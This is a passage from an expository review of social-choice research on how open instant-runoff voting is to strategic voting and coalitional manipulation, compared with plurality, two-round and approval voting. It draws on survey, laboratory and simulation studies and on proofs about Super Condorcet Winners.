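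How much a voter can gain by misreporting depends on what she knows and on how others vote, so Eggers and Nowacki varied both. They gave voters a range of possible results around an expected one, and made the range narrower or wider. They also let strategic voting build up over a series of hypothetical polls, so that a voter could face mostly honest ballots or mostly strategic ones. Earlier research had usually assumed that a voter knew everyone else's ballot and that all those ballots were honest.

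When voters had fairly precise beliefs and others did little strategic voting, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap grew when beliefs were less precise and strategic voting was more common.

The library town suggests why the gap should widen when other people vote strategically. Under plurality, each supporter who abandons M leaves it further behind and gives the rest more reason to follow. Under IRV, a compromise by some voters removes the need for others to compromise. Three of S's 33 supporters were enough to elect M by compromising, and the other 30 lost nothing by voting honestly.

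Eggers and Nowacki also report a result less favorable to IRV. When beliefs are precise and everyone else votes honestly, the share of voters who could gain from a strategic ballot is higher on average under IRV than under plurality, and for some profiles much higher. The average gain across all voters is still only a fifth as large under IRV, so those who can gain must typically stand to gain less than a fifth as much. These opportunities tend to vanish once beliefs become vaguer or other voters more strategic.

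So a claim that IRV leaves almost nobody with a reason to misreport is wrong for a well-polled electorate of honest voters. A claim that honesty costs the average voter much less than under plurality is well supported. The main analysis keeps preferences fixed when the rule changes, which is a little artificial, since parties and candidates adapt to the rules. Letting the rule affect preferences or the number of parties did not alter the main conclusions. (Groups that can coordinate pose a separate problem, but there too Green-Armytage found IRV the least vulnerable of eight rules in simulations.)

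### Does a higher chance of being decisive mean more strategy?

*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz 2025, *Political Analysis*) derives the chance that one ballot changes the winner under IRV, for any number of candidates and voters. The formula separates direct pivotality, where ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, from indirect pivotality, where ranking one candidate makes another win.

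An invented example using names from Alaska's 2022 House race shows both. In this example, Sarah Palin wins every tie and Chris Bye, a minor candidate, loses every tie.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye, Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich, Bye, Palin, Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin, Peltola, Begich, Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola, Bye, Begich, Palin |

If one further voter stays at home, Bye ties with Begich and is eliminated. Begich rises to 60,000, ties with Palin and is eliminated, and Palin then ties with Peltola at 120,000 and wins. If that voter instead ranks Peltola first, Peltola wins by one vote, which is direct pivotality. If the voter ranks Bye, Begich and Palin and leaves Peltola off, Bye survives the first round by one vote and takes Begich's 30,000 ballots. Palin is then eliminated with 60,000 votes to Bye's 60,001, and her ballots elect Peltola, so the voter has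 changed the winner from Palin to the only candidate they left unranked.

To get the overall probability, Baltz goes through every order in which the candidates could drop out, of which there are 120 with five candidates. For each order, the formula multiplies the chance of that order by the chance of a tie or near-tie that the ballot would tip, then adds up the results. Multiplying each result by the change in the voter's utility before adding gives the expected value of the ballot. To keep the formula short enough to print, Baltz treats the comparisons between vote totals as independent, both within a round and across rounds. This is unrealistic, since a candidate who leads in one round is likely to lead in the next.

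Baltz then simulated the same electorates voting under both rules and found broadly similar pivotal probabilities. The electorates had 1,000 voters and three, four or five candidates. When half of the voters shared one ranking and the rest ranked at random, the total pivotal probability averaged about one in a million under IRV and one in ten million under plurality. When support was spread evenly, the total may have been slightly higher under IRV with three candidates, and was not clearly higher under either rule with four or five. Baltz takes these results to suggest that the rules may offer similar strategic opportunities.

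This is consistent with Eggers and Nowacki, because Baltz compares casting a ballot with not voting, whereas Eggers and Nowacki compare the best ballot with the honest one. A voter can be decisive without having any reason to misreport. In a majority vote between two options, for example, every voter has some chance of being decisive, but no one can gain by voting for the option she likes less. The chance of being decisive can therefore be similar even when the gain from misreporting differs fivefold.

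The studies also define a pivotal event differently. Eggers and Nowacki work round by round and count any tie that decides who is eliminated, while Baltz counts only ties that change the final winner. Changing the order of elimination doesn't benefit the voter if the winner stays the same, so this difference matters less than it may seem. For three candidates, the two sets of formulas agree once their conventions are matched.

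The survey-based results deserve more weight as evidence about incentives because they use real voters' preferences and measure how much a voter can gain by misreporting. The totals in Baltz's simulations add up the probabilities for every possible ballot, and with five candidates there are 120 complete rankings under IRV but only five votes under plurality. This makes it harder to tell from the totals what incentive a single voter faces. The formula is still useful because researchers can apply it to real polls and to more than four candidates.

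### What voters did in the laboratory

Under plurality, many voters act on the incentive to misreport. *Who votes more strategically?* reviews a large body of research on surveys and election results. Estimates of how many people vote strategically vary widely, partly because researchers define strategic voting differently, but it is generally common enough to help explain results in British, Canadian and American plurality elections. In recent British elections, older voters did it more than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones.

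Real ballots from IRV elections cannot answer the same question, because they show how people ranked the candidates and not how they felt about them. A laboratory gets round this by paying participants according to who wins. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, did so with 734 people in Paris, Lille and Montreal. In groups of 21 or 63, they chose among five candidates on a line from 0 to 20:

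- A at 1 and E at 19, the extremes
- B at 6 and D at 14, the moderates
- C at 10, the centrist and Condorcet winner

Each participant drew a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Everyone knew how the positions were distributed. A group voted four times in a row under the same rule, seeing the scores after each election, and then drew new positions and changed rules. All 23 groups used plurality and two-round voting, in which the two leading candidates meet in a second vote. Six groups of 21 participants then used approval voting, and four used IRV.

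The experimenters compared each ballot with the predictions of two models, one in which the voter votes honestly and one in which she maximises her expected earnings and can foresee the others' votes with slight error. The table gives the share of ballots each model predicted correctly in the first and fourth elections, counting only cases in which the model made a single prediction.

| Rule | Elections | Won by C | Honest model, first → fourth | Strategic model, first → fourth |
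|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49% | 68.7% → 44.7% | 53.8% → 86.7% |
| Two-round | 92 | 54% | 74.3% → 54.9% | 53.8% → 63.2% |
| Approval | 24 | 79% | no single prediction | 86.7% → 87.4% |
| IRV | 16 | 0% | 95.7% → 88.5% of pairs | not computed |

Under plurality, participants quickly learned to abandon candidates who could not win. Their votes concentrated on two of the three central candidates, though not always the same two. Under approval voting, they mostly followed a simple strategic rule from the start. A voter following this rule approves everyone she prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the main challenger. An approval ballot is clearly dishonest only if it approves one candidate but omits another the voter likes better, which happened in 78 of 5,040 comparisons.

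In two-round voting, participants' behaviour was best described by the rule of voting for whichever of the three leading candidates one likes best, which predicted 75.6% of the ballots in the fourth election. This rule sometimes conflicts with the strategic vote. A participant at position 7, for example, earned 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. C would beat anyone in the second round, so helping C to get there was worth 17. B and D had equal chances against each other, so a second round between them was worth 16 on average. She should therefore have voted for C, although she preferred B and B was a strong candidate. Moderate voters faced this kind of conflict between strategic and honest voting in 91 cases, and chose the strategic vote in only 17. Voters near the extremes, who only had to give up on a hopeless favourite, usually did so.

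Under IRV, a useful compromise vote generally depends on the reasoning that the voter at position 7 missed. People readily desert a hopeless favourite, but doing so gains them nothing under IRV.

### Are people honest under IRV because strategy is too hard?

Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, use rules of thumb when it is harder, and rank honestly when it is too hard for them, as it is under IRV. Their evidence for honest ranking under IRV is thinner than for the other claims. It comes from 84 people, and they did not compute the best strategic ballot under IRV, so they could not check whether participants would have gained by voting strategically.

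The figure of about 91% honesty is the share of candidate pairs ranked honestly, not the share of honest ballots. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so a voter who swaps her top two and is otherwise honest scores 90%. The figure would be about the same if everybody had cast a compromise vote of this kind. The score also fell over the four elections, which one would not expect if participants had simply settled on honesty.

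Honesty may have been a good strategy in this experiment anyway. If everybody ranks honestly, B and D each hold at least eight of the 21 ballots once A and E are eliminated, and C holds at most five. No single voter can save C by switching to it from B or D. The last round between B and D is very close, with ten voters on each side and one at position 10 who earns the same from either, and ranking the two honestly is best in that round. People who voted honestly may have done so because a strategic vote was too complex to work out, but many of them had little to gain from one.

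In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) later tested the idea more directly. Each of 104 participants in Quebec City and Montreal voted in a group with three computerised voters. Participants saw the computer ballots beforehand, so they only had to work out which ranking would do best, with three or four candidates worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 dollars. Everyone voted on six sets of computer ballots, twice in a row on each, under both IRV and the Borda count, which uses the same ranked ballot. Participants had to pass a test on each rule before voting, so plain confusion about the rules cannot explain the results.

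| Ballots on the first try | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest ballot | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Honest except for a swap of the top two | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Ballot closest to the computer voters' ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

(The categories overlap, since an honest ballot, for example, is sometimes the best one.)

The first row supports the idea that strategy is harder under IRV. Even the 35.4% overstates participants' skill, because they cast the same ballots 34.4% of the time when those ballots were not the best. Under Borda the corresponding figure was 20.4%, which suggests that participants were responding to the situation. Those who found a best ballot under Borda kept it on the second try 91.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% under IRV. Practice raised the share of best ballots significantly under Borda but not under IRV.

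But most participants did not respond to the difficulty by voting honestly. They swapped their top two choices almost twice as often as they ranked all the candidates truthfully. Dellis and Kröger note that this resembles the sensible vote under plurality when one's favourite is trailing, so participants may have carried over a habit from a rule where it works. In the three situations with three candidates, the habit had little to do with the payoff. A, B and C are the participant's first, second and third choices. Given the computer ballots and random tie-breaks, the expected earnings are as follows.

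| Computer ballots | Honest ballot earns | Swapped ballot earns | Voted honestly | Swapped top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA, CAB, CBA | $22.50 | $25.00 | 18.3% | 39.4% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | $27.50 | $25.00 | 22.1% | 35.6% |
| BAC, BAC, CAB | $32.50 | $30.00 | 25.0% | 56.7% |

The swap gained participants $2.50 when the three computer voters cast BCA, CAB and CBA, and lost them $2.50 in the other two cases. In one losing case, BAC, CAB and CAB, participants swapped nearly as often as when it earned them money. They swapped most often in the other, BAC, BAC and CAB. But there two of the three computer voters also cast the swapped ballot, BAC, so some participants may only have been following the majority.

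These voters struggled to find the best ballot under IRV because they found it difficult to follow a short chain of eliminations. Bartholdi and Orlin's hardness result cannot explain this, since the voters had just six rankings to choose from and could see every other ballot. Skill with numbers helped participants find the best ballot under Borda but made no difference under IRV, though participants with a graduate degree did better.

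Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether complexity discourages strategic voting. An older experiment by Herzberg and Wilson, in which committees voted through agendas of different lengths, found little sign that longer agendas made strategic voting rarer. Van der Straeten and colleagues report that it seemed to be most frequent at intermediate lengths. Dellis and Kröger's design may encourage participants to experiment with their rankings. A participant who sees three ballots and a list of payoffs knows there is a puzzle to solve, and in a group of four her vote is often decisive. A voter in a large election has less information and less reason to look for an alternative to her honest ranking. The comparison with Borda also does not show how the same people would have done under plurality.

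Complexity therefore seems to stop strategic votes from succeeding under IRV more than it stops voters from misreporting. Honest ranking is still reasonable for a voter who cannot do the calculation, since Eggers and Nowacki's figures imply that it loses little on average. Swapping the top two out of habit is a poor substitute because it can eliminate a favourite who would have won.

Parties can do the calculation for voters, however. In some countries with ranked ballots, parties recommend a complete ranking to their supporters. A party with good polling can work out which candidate should survive the early rounds and ask thousands of people to rank the candidates accordingly.

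## Why is instant-runoff voting hard for a coalition to manipulate?

A party that recommends a ranking to thousands of supporters can change results that no single voter could. IRV is still harder to manipulate this way than most other rules. In most elections, one option would hold an above-average number of ballots whichever rivals were still in the count, and no coalition can stop that option from winning. Neither the library town nor Alaska in August 2022 had such an option.

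### What counts as coalitional manipulation

Coalitional manipulation is a joint change of ballots, by voters who all prefer the new winner, that changes the result. Let *P* be the honest profile and *f* the voting rule. The rule is coalitionally manipulable at *P* if there is a profile *Q*, with the same voters and options, such that

- f(Q) ≠ f(P), and
- every voter whose ballot differs between *P* and *Q* prefers f(Q) to f(P), judged by her ballot in *P*.

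The coalition can be any size and its members can cast different ballots, while everybody else votes honestly. A rule's manipulation rate is the share of profiles in a collection at which a coalition can manipulate the rule. If a random model generates the profiles, the rate is the probability of drawing such a profile.

A manipulation is easy to find when a majority prefers another option to the IRV winner, because those voters can all rank that option first and elect it outright. In the library town, 61 voters prefer the mixed centre (M) to the library (L), so they could do this, although three of the sports hall's (S's) supporters would be enough. IRV, like plurality, is therefore manipulable whenever the Condorcet winner loses or no Condorcet winner exists.

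IRV can be manipulated even when honest voting would elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose that L had 37 first choices, M 32 and S 31, with lower preferences following the same pattern as before. If everyone votes honestly, S is eliminated and M beats L by 63 to 37. But if two of L's supporters cast a push-over vote for S, the first count is L 35, S 33 and M 32. M is then eliminated, and L beats S by 51 to 49.

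### The Super Condorcet Winner

M was vulnerable in that example because it had slightly less than a third of the first choices. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, turned this observation into a general condition. For a set *K* of options that contains *c*, let s_K(c) be the number of voters who rank *c* above everything else in *K*. This is the number of ballots *c* would hold if exactly the options in *K* remained in the count. With *n* voters, *c* is a Super Condorcet Winner if

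s_K(c) > n / |K|

for every such set of two or more options. In words, *c* has an above-average share of first choices in every subset of options that contains it.

With three options, a Super Condorcet Winner is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first choices. With four, it must meet seven conditions, one for each of its three two-way contests, its three three-way contests and the full field. An option that more than half of the voters rank first always qualifies.

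If *c* is a Super Condorcet Winner, IRV elects it and no coalition can change the result. The proof takes five steps.

1. In an honest count, *c* holds more than the average number of ballots in every round. The lowest total can never be above the average, so *c* survives every round and wins.
2. Now suppose that a coalition changes its ballots and elects another option, *d*. All its members honestly prefer *d* to *c*.
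3. Look at the round of the new count in which *c* goes out, and let *K* be the options still present. Since *d* goes on to win, *K* contains both *c* and *d*.
4. On honest ballots, no member of the coalition would count for *c* in this round, because each ranks *d* higher. The s_K(c) ballots that do count for *c* all belong to voters outside the coalition, who have not changed them.
5. So *c* still holds at least s_K(c) ballots, which is more than n/|K|. Its total is above the average and cannot be the lowest, which contradicts the assumption that *c* goes out.

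A manipulated count may reach sets of options that the honest count never reaches, which is why the condition has to cover every set.

Another change to the town's figures illustrates the proof. Suppose L has 36 first choices, M has 34 and S has 30. M would win if everyone voted honestly, and L's supporters would again like to eliminate it in the first round. To do that, they would need L and S to have at least 34 ballots each, or 68 in total. But only 66 voters do not rank M first, and L's supporters cannot reduce M's total by moving their own ballots from L to S.

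A Super Condorcet Winner must also be a Condorcet winner, so only M could qualify in the original town. It has 28 first choices and would need 34. In Alaska, Begich was the Condorcet winner but also had too few first choices, with 28.5%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose 49 voters rank L, M, S, 32 rank M, S, L and 19 rank S, M, L. M wins with less than a third of the first choices, yet no coalition can get a winner it prefers by voting differently. L's supporters could push S past M, but M's supporters all prefer S to L, so S would then win, and L's supporters rank S last. Only the 19 supporters of S prefer S to M, and they are too few to get M eliminated.

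The same idea shows that, ties aside, if no coalition can manipulate plurality at a given profile, none can manipulate IRV there either. Suppose plurality elects *w* and no coalition can manipulate the result. Then for each rival *c*, the voters who prefer *c* to *w* must be fewer than those who rank *w* first, or they could elect *c* by all voting for it. In any set *K* that contains both, only voters who prefer *c* to *w* can count for *c*, while *w* keeps all its first-place ballots, so *c* has fewer ballots than *w*. This holds for every rival, so *w* has the highest total in every set that contains it, which makes it a Super Condorcet Winner. IRV therefore elects *w* too, and no coalition can manipulate that result.

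### How much agreement does each rule need?

To measure how much the rules differ, Durand uses a random model called the Perturbed Culture, which Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. Each voter independently adopts the same fixed ranking of the *m* options, 1, 2, …, *m*, with probability θ, and otherwise draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. θ measures how much voters agree, from completely random rankings at θ = 0 to identical rankings at θ = 1.

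Option 1 wins under honest voting once the electorate is large. Under plurality its expected share of the vote is θ + (1 − θ)/m, which combines everyone who adopted the fixed ranking with an equal share of the rest. A rival *c* can count on the voters who prefer it to option 1, who are half of those with random rankings, or (1 − θ)/2. If they all name *c*, they succeed when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m.

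Multiplying both sides by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives m − 2 > (3m − 2)θ, or

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

In a large electorate, the actual shares are almost certain to be close to the expected ones. The probability that a coalition can manipulate the result therefore tends to 1 below this threshold and to 0 above it. With four options, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%.

The two-round system is harder to manipulate because option 1 would win any second round it reached. The coalition behind *c* must therefore lift both *c* and some third option *d* above option 1 in the first round. It has to give *c* θ + (1 − θ)/m of the vote, but it can give *d* (1 − θ)/(2m) less, because that share of voters honestly rank *d* first while preferring option 1 to *c*. Setting the sum of these two requirements equal to the coalition's size, (1 − θ)/2, gives a threshold of (m − 3)/(5m − 3). The threshold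 is 1/17, or about 5.9%, with four options and zero with three, since the two-round system and IRV are then the same rule.

Under IRV, the threshold is zero for any number of options. When *k* options remain, option 1's expected share of the ballots is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k whenever θ is above zero. Option 1 is therefore almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner in a large electorate, even if voters agree only slightly.

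The probability approaches its limit exponentially fast as the number of voters grows, so the thresholds are also informative for finite electorates. The rate depends on the distance from the threshold. Durand's bound contains the square of that distance, so by that bound, halving a small θ under IRV requires about four times as many voters for the same assurance.

The model favours IRV in an important way, because it gives one option an advantage in every comparison and otherwise scatters voters' preferences at random, so there are no rival camps with a compromise between them. A centre squeeze almost never happens in a large electorate of this kind. Durand accepts that the model is unrealistic in detail and compares it to the simplified models that physicists use to explain how magnets lose their magnetism. Preliminary work with the Mallows model gave a similar result for IRV.

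*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compares 22 voting systems and finds that IRV and its variants are generally the most resistant to manipulation. This seems not to hold when preferences are single-peaked along a line, as they are in the library town. Plurality cannot be more resistant than IRV there, given the proof above, so any method that outperforms IRV must be a different one.

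### Real ballots and random ballots

Durand also looked for Super Condorcet Winners in real preferences, using 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users and 162 American ranked-choice elections whose ballots FairVote supplied. The table has so many profiles because Durand made several slightly altered copies of each.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
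| IRV not manipulable | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |

In both the Netflix and FairVote data, a coalition could have changed the IRV result in only about 4% of profiles. The presence of a Super Condorcet Winner explains why IRV was safe in 98% of the remaining Netflix profiles and more than 99% of the remaining FairVote profiles.

The two collections have different weaknesses. The Netflix users had no election to influence, but people may not disagree about films in the way they disagree about public decisions. The FairVote ballots come from real contests, but many of them are partial, and Durand filled in the missing ranks at random. A voter who listed only one candidate is therefore assigned preferences among the others that she may not have. The altered copies add much less evidence than new elections would.

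The results differ if every ranking is equally likely and θ is exactly zero. Theorists regard this as close to a worst case because no option has a built-in advantage. Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that the manipulation rates of plurality, the Borda count and several other rules then tend to 1 as the electorate grows. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) proves the same for the two-round system with four or more options, but the limit for IRV is always below 1.

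Their proof relies on the fact that, in a large random electorate, IRV is almost certain to be manipulable if there is no Super Condorcet Winner. Suppose that the winner *c* has fewer ballots than average when only the options in some set *S* remain. The coalition needs two groups of voters, all of whom rank *c* last. One group lowers the options outside *S* so that they are eliminated first. The other spreads its ballots over *c*'s rivals in *S* until each has more than *c*, so *c* is eliminated next. The totals in a large random electorate are so close that a tiny fraction of the voters can do both.

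The limiting manipulation rate is therefore the probability that no Super Condorcet Winner exists. With three options, *c* must have a majority over each of two rivals and more than a third of the first choices. In a large electorate, these three margins behave like correlated normal variables. Their correlations are 1/3 between the two majorities, and 1/√2 between each majority and the first-choice margin. The standard formula for the chance that all three are positive, multiplied by three because any option could be *c*, gives a manipulation rate of

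1/4 − (3/4π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 16.9%.

With more options, de Panafieu and colleagues computed the limit numerically.

| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation rate of IRV | 16.9% | 34.7% | 49.9% | 62.2% | 71.6% | 78.5% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |

So IRV can lose its protection against manipulation when there are many options and opinion is evenly scattered. Each added option creates new sets in which the winner must be above average, and the limit tends to 1 as the number of options grows. The Netflix profiles are much less vulnerable than this, presumably because some films are more popular than others.

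### The cost of a monotone rule

IRV can violate monotonicity, the requirement that extra support should never make an option lose. Someone who finds this unacceptable can choose another ranked rule, and Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates how much resistance to manipulation they would lose. The study extends the Perturbed Culture analysis to all the standard ranked rules and finds that many of them fall into groups with identical thresholds. In the table, a lower figure means that a rule needs less agreement among voters to be safe from manipulation.

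| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | 0 | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 14.3% | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Black | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Plurality | 14.3% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Borda | 25.0% | 40.0% | 72.7% |

The rules in the third, fourth and fifth rows all elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. When there is none, Maximin elects the option whose worst two-way result is the least bad, Baldwin repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score, and Black elects the Borda winner.

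The threshold of 1/7 for maximin comes from burying. Suppose a coalition wants *d* to replace the Condorcet winner, *c*. Its members cannot improve *d*'s result against *c*, because they already rank *d* higher. But they can rank *c* below some third option *e*, so that *c* appears to lose badly to *e*. The voters who prefer *c* to both *d* and *e* will still support *c* in that contest. If they outnumber the voters who prefer *d* to *c*, *c*'s worst result remains better than *d*'s and the attempt fails. In the Perturbed Culture this means

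θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2,

which simplifies to θ > 1/7. Under IRV, burying would achieve nothing.

The thresholds can be converted to majorities, because in this model the leading option beats each rival with a share of (1 + θ)/2. Under maximin, a large electorate is safe from manipulation once the leader wins its two-way contests by more than about 57 to 43. With four options, plurality needs 60 to 40 and the Borda count 70 to 30, while IRV needs only a clear majority. Switching from IRV to maximin, ranked pairs or Schulze, which are all monotone, therefore means losing the protection in contests closer than about 57 to 43. The Borda count is also monotone, but switching to it with four options means losing the protection in contests closer than 70 to 30.

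Most of this order also holds for real preferences. In both collections, manipulation rates differ by less than half a percentage point within the maximin family and within the Baldwin family, apart from Dodgson, which is hard to compute exactly. In the Netflix data, IRV's rate stays below 12% with anywhere from three to eleven options. The two-round system matches IRV with three options but becomes more manipulable than the maximin family at seven or eight options, rather than at nine as the model predicts. The predictions are less accurate for Bucklin voting and some rules based on last places. Durand does not cover approval voting, which Green-Armytage places among the most vulnerable rules.

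Although IRV has a lower rate of manipulability overall, it can be manipulated at some profiles where other rules cannot. In one of Durand's examples, nine voters face five options. One voter ranks A first. Each of the other four options is ranked first by two voters, who all put A second. For any two rivals, five of the nine voters prefer A to both, so no coalition trying to elect a rival can make A appear to lose a two-way contest. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner therefore chooses A and is immune to manipulation here. IRV eliminates A in the first round because A has only one first-choice vote. Seven of the nine voters prefer A to whichever option wins, and they could have elected A by ranking it first.

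Some rules combine the two kinds of protection. The proof for Super Condorcet Winners extends to several variants of IRV that always elect a Condorcet winner. The simplest checks for a Condorcet winner before the count begins and uses IRV only if there is none. Such a rule would have elected M in the library town and Begich in Alaska. But it does not satisfy later-no-harm, so ranking a second choice could hurt a voter's favourite.

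### Does the difficulty of the calculation protect IRV?

A theorem that Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 seems to give IRV a second protection against manipulation. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter who knows every other ballot can submit a ranking that elects a given option. Checking any one ranking is easy by running the count. But a method that found the answer quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most experts believe that no such method exists.

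But this is only a worst-case result, and it has little bearing on short lists of options. Coleman and Teague (2007), in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, show that manipulation is hard only if the numbers of voters and options can both grow. If either is fixed, they give a workable method for manipulating the election, even for a coalition.

A single voter looking for a strategic ballot doesn't have to try every ranking. At each round she works out which option, *x*, would be eliminated without her ballot. She can let *x* go and keep her ballot free for later rounds, or she can rank *x* next, which may save it and eliminate another option but commits her ballot to *x* until *x* is eliminated. She has no choices to make while her ballot is committed, so there are far fewer paths to check than rankings. *When are elections with few candidates hard to manipulate* (Conitzer, Sandholm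 and Lang, 2007) turns this into a method whose running time grows at most in proportion to 1.62^m, where *m* is the number of options. For ten options, 1.62^m is about 125, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings.

Typical cases are easier still. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, improved the method and tried it on millions of elections. With 128 options and 128 other voters ranking at random, an ordinary desktop computer of the time took about three minutes on average to find a successful ballot or show that none existed. Elections using ballots drawn from two real decisions were also easy to solve. In one, ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and in the other a university committee had ranked candidates for a post.

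A coalition whose members cast different ballots has more combinations to consider. Coleman and Teague's method takes time proportional to the number of possible rankings, which is only 120 with five options but too large to be practical with fifteen. They also tested a simple shortcut and concluded that it would not usually work. Even with few options, the problem is hard if voters carry different weights, as shareholders do, because the coalition must then divide unequal blocks of votes exactly. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang's hardness results for this case do not apply when everyone has one vote.

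Recent work on real elections suggests that a long list of candidates is seldom a serious obstacle to working out a strategy. *Simpler Than You Think* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2026) examines 110 ranked-choice contests in New York, Alaska and Portland to find how many extra ballots each losing candidate would have needed to win, and how those ballots should have ranked the candidates. New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary had 13 candidates, who could have been eliminated in about six billion orders. The method makes the search manageable by first dropping candidates who could not affect the result even with a given number of added ballots. For additions of less than 20%, the most efficient way to help a candidate was always to add ballots that ranked that candidate first.

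This fits the view that the winning strategy is usually simple, but a campaign that turns out more of its own supporters is not asking anyone to misreport their preferences. The result does not measure how often existing voters could have gained by changing their ballots. An earlier study of polls for the 2024 Republican primaries, by some of the same researchers, found that backing a rival was often the best use of extra ballots.

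The main obstacle to manipulation is a lack of information. All these methods assume the other ballots are known, but a campaign has only polls. Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues (2025) add in *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* that the calculation is largely irrelevant in a large election, because one ballot will almost never affect more than one round. They calculate that, with four candidates, opportunities to manipulate when all four remain are less than half as likely as opportunities when three remain. They advise voters to consider only the round of three.

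### Can large groups coordinate?

Getting thousands of voters to misreport their preferences together is hard, but how much this limits manipulation in practice depends on which ballots the coalition needs. Under plurality, all members can name the same option, and extra members do no harm. A compromise under IRV can be just as simple. In the original library town, M wins if anywhere from three to all 33 of S's supporters rank M first. A party can organise this by recommending the same ranking to everybody.

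A push-over requires much more precision. When the first choices were L 37, M 32 and S 31, exactly two of L's supporters had to rank S first. If four had done so, S, their last choice, would have won. Carrasco and colleagues note that coalitions under IRV often face this problem, because some like-minded voters have to misreport their preferences while others vote honestly. A coalition can't achieve that by giving everyone the same recommendation.

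De Panafieu and colleagues accept that coordination is difficult, but they treat the manipulation rate as a measure of the regret that voters may feel after an honest vote, which matters even if nobody plans a manipulation. When the town publishes its ballots, the sports hall's supporters will see that three of them could have stopped the library by ranking the mixed centre first. Durand adds that such regret can undermine trust in the result.

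On this reading, the rate of about 4% in the Netflix and FairVote data means that if everyone had voted honestly, there would rarely have been a group that could have done better by voting differently. But the rate doesn't account for how many voters were in such a group or how much they lost. It is also of little use to a voter deciding how to vote, because she can't see the other ballots. The expected gains that Eggers and Nowacki measured are a better guide for that decision.

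## Is approval voting more or less open to strategy?

Green-Armytage's simulations place approval voting among the rules that coalitions can most often manipulate. Yet Brams and Fishburn (1978) proved in *Approval Voting* that it is the most strategy-proof rule of its type. Both findings hold because they rest on different definitions of an honest approval ballot. Under approval voting, a voter never has a reason to abandon her favourite, as she sometimes does under plurality and IRV. But she often has a reason to withhold approval from her second choice, and if enough voters do so, similar options split the vote as they would under plurality.

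### A voter has several honest ballots

Suppose a voter in the library town ranks the library (L) first, the mixed centre (M) second and the sports hall (S) last. She has one honest vote under plurality and one honest complete ranking under IRV. Under approval voting she has two honest ballots, L alone or L and M. Both are honest because neither approves an option while leaving out one she likes better, so her ranking does not determine which one she should cast.

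This makes a strategic approval ballot hard to define. Few approval ballots are strategic if the term covers only those that contradict the voter's ranking, but strategy is hard to avoid if it also covers choosing where to stop approving by guessing how others will vote. The political scientist Richard Niemi argued in 1984 that a rule with several honest ballots "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically", as Laslier (2006) recounts in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*.

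How far down their rankings voters approve can matter more than the rankings themselves. The library town elects L if everyone approves one plan and M if everyone approves two. Even S can win on honest ballots, with 47 approvals, if the 14 voters who rank M, S, L approve both M and S while everyone else approves only their favourite. *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) shows more generally that the possible approval winners include the winners under IRV, Condorcet methods and points systems such as the Borda count.

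### What Brams and Fishburn proved

Brams and Fishburn compared approval voting only with other single-round rules under which voters mark options without ranking them, so their comparison does not cover IRV. The rules they compared differ in how many options a voter may mark, and plurality allows only one.

A ballot is dominated if some other permitted ballot always serves the voter at least as well and sometimes better. If voters never cast dominated ballots and judge ties sensibly, the ballots they might cast under approval voting are exactly those that approve all of their favourites and none of their least-liked options. Judging ties sensibly means, for example, that someone who prefers *a* to *b* likes a tie between them less than a win for *a* and more than a win for *b*. Approving a favourite can only help it, so a voter has no reason to withhold that approval, however others vote.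 IRV does not guarantee this, and three supporters of S had to rank M above it to stop the library.

How far the protection goes depends on how many levels of preference a voter has.

| Levels of preference | Undominated approval ballots |
|---|---|
| Two (good and bad options) | Exactly one, and it is honest |
| Three | More than one, all honest |
| Four or more | More than one, some of them dishonest |

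Approval voting is the only rule in the comparison that gives a single best ballot to every voter who sorts the proposals into two levels of preference. It is also the only one that gives voters with three levels no reason to vote dishonestly. These results are consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which applies when voters may hold any preferences.

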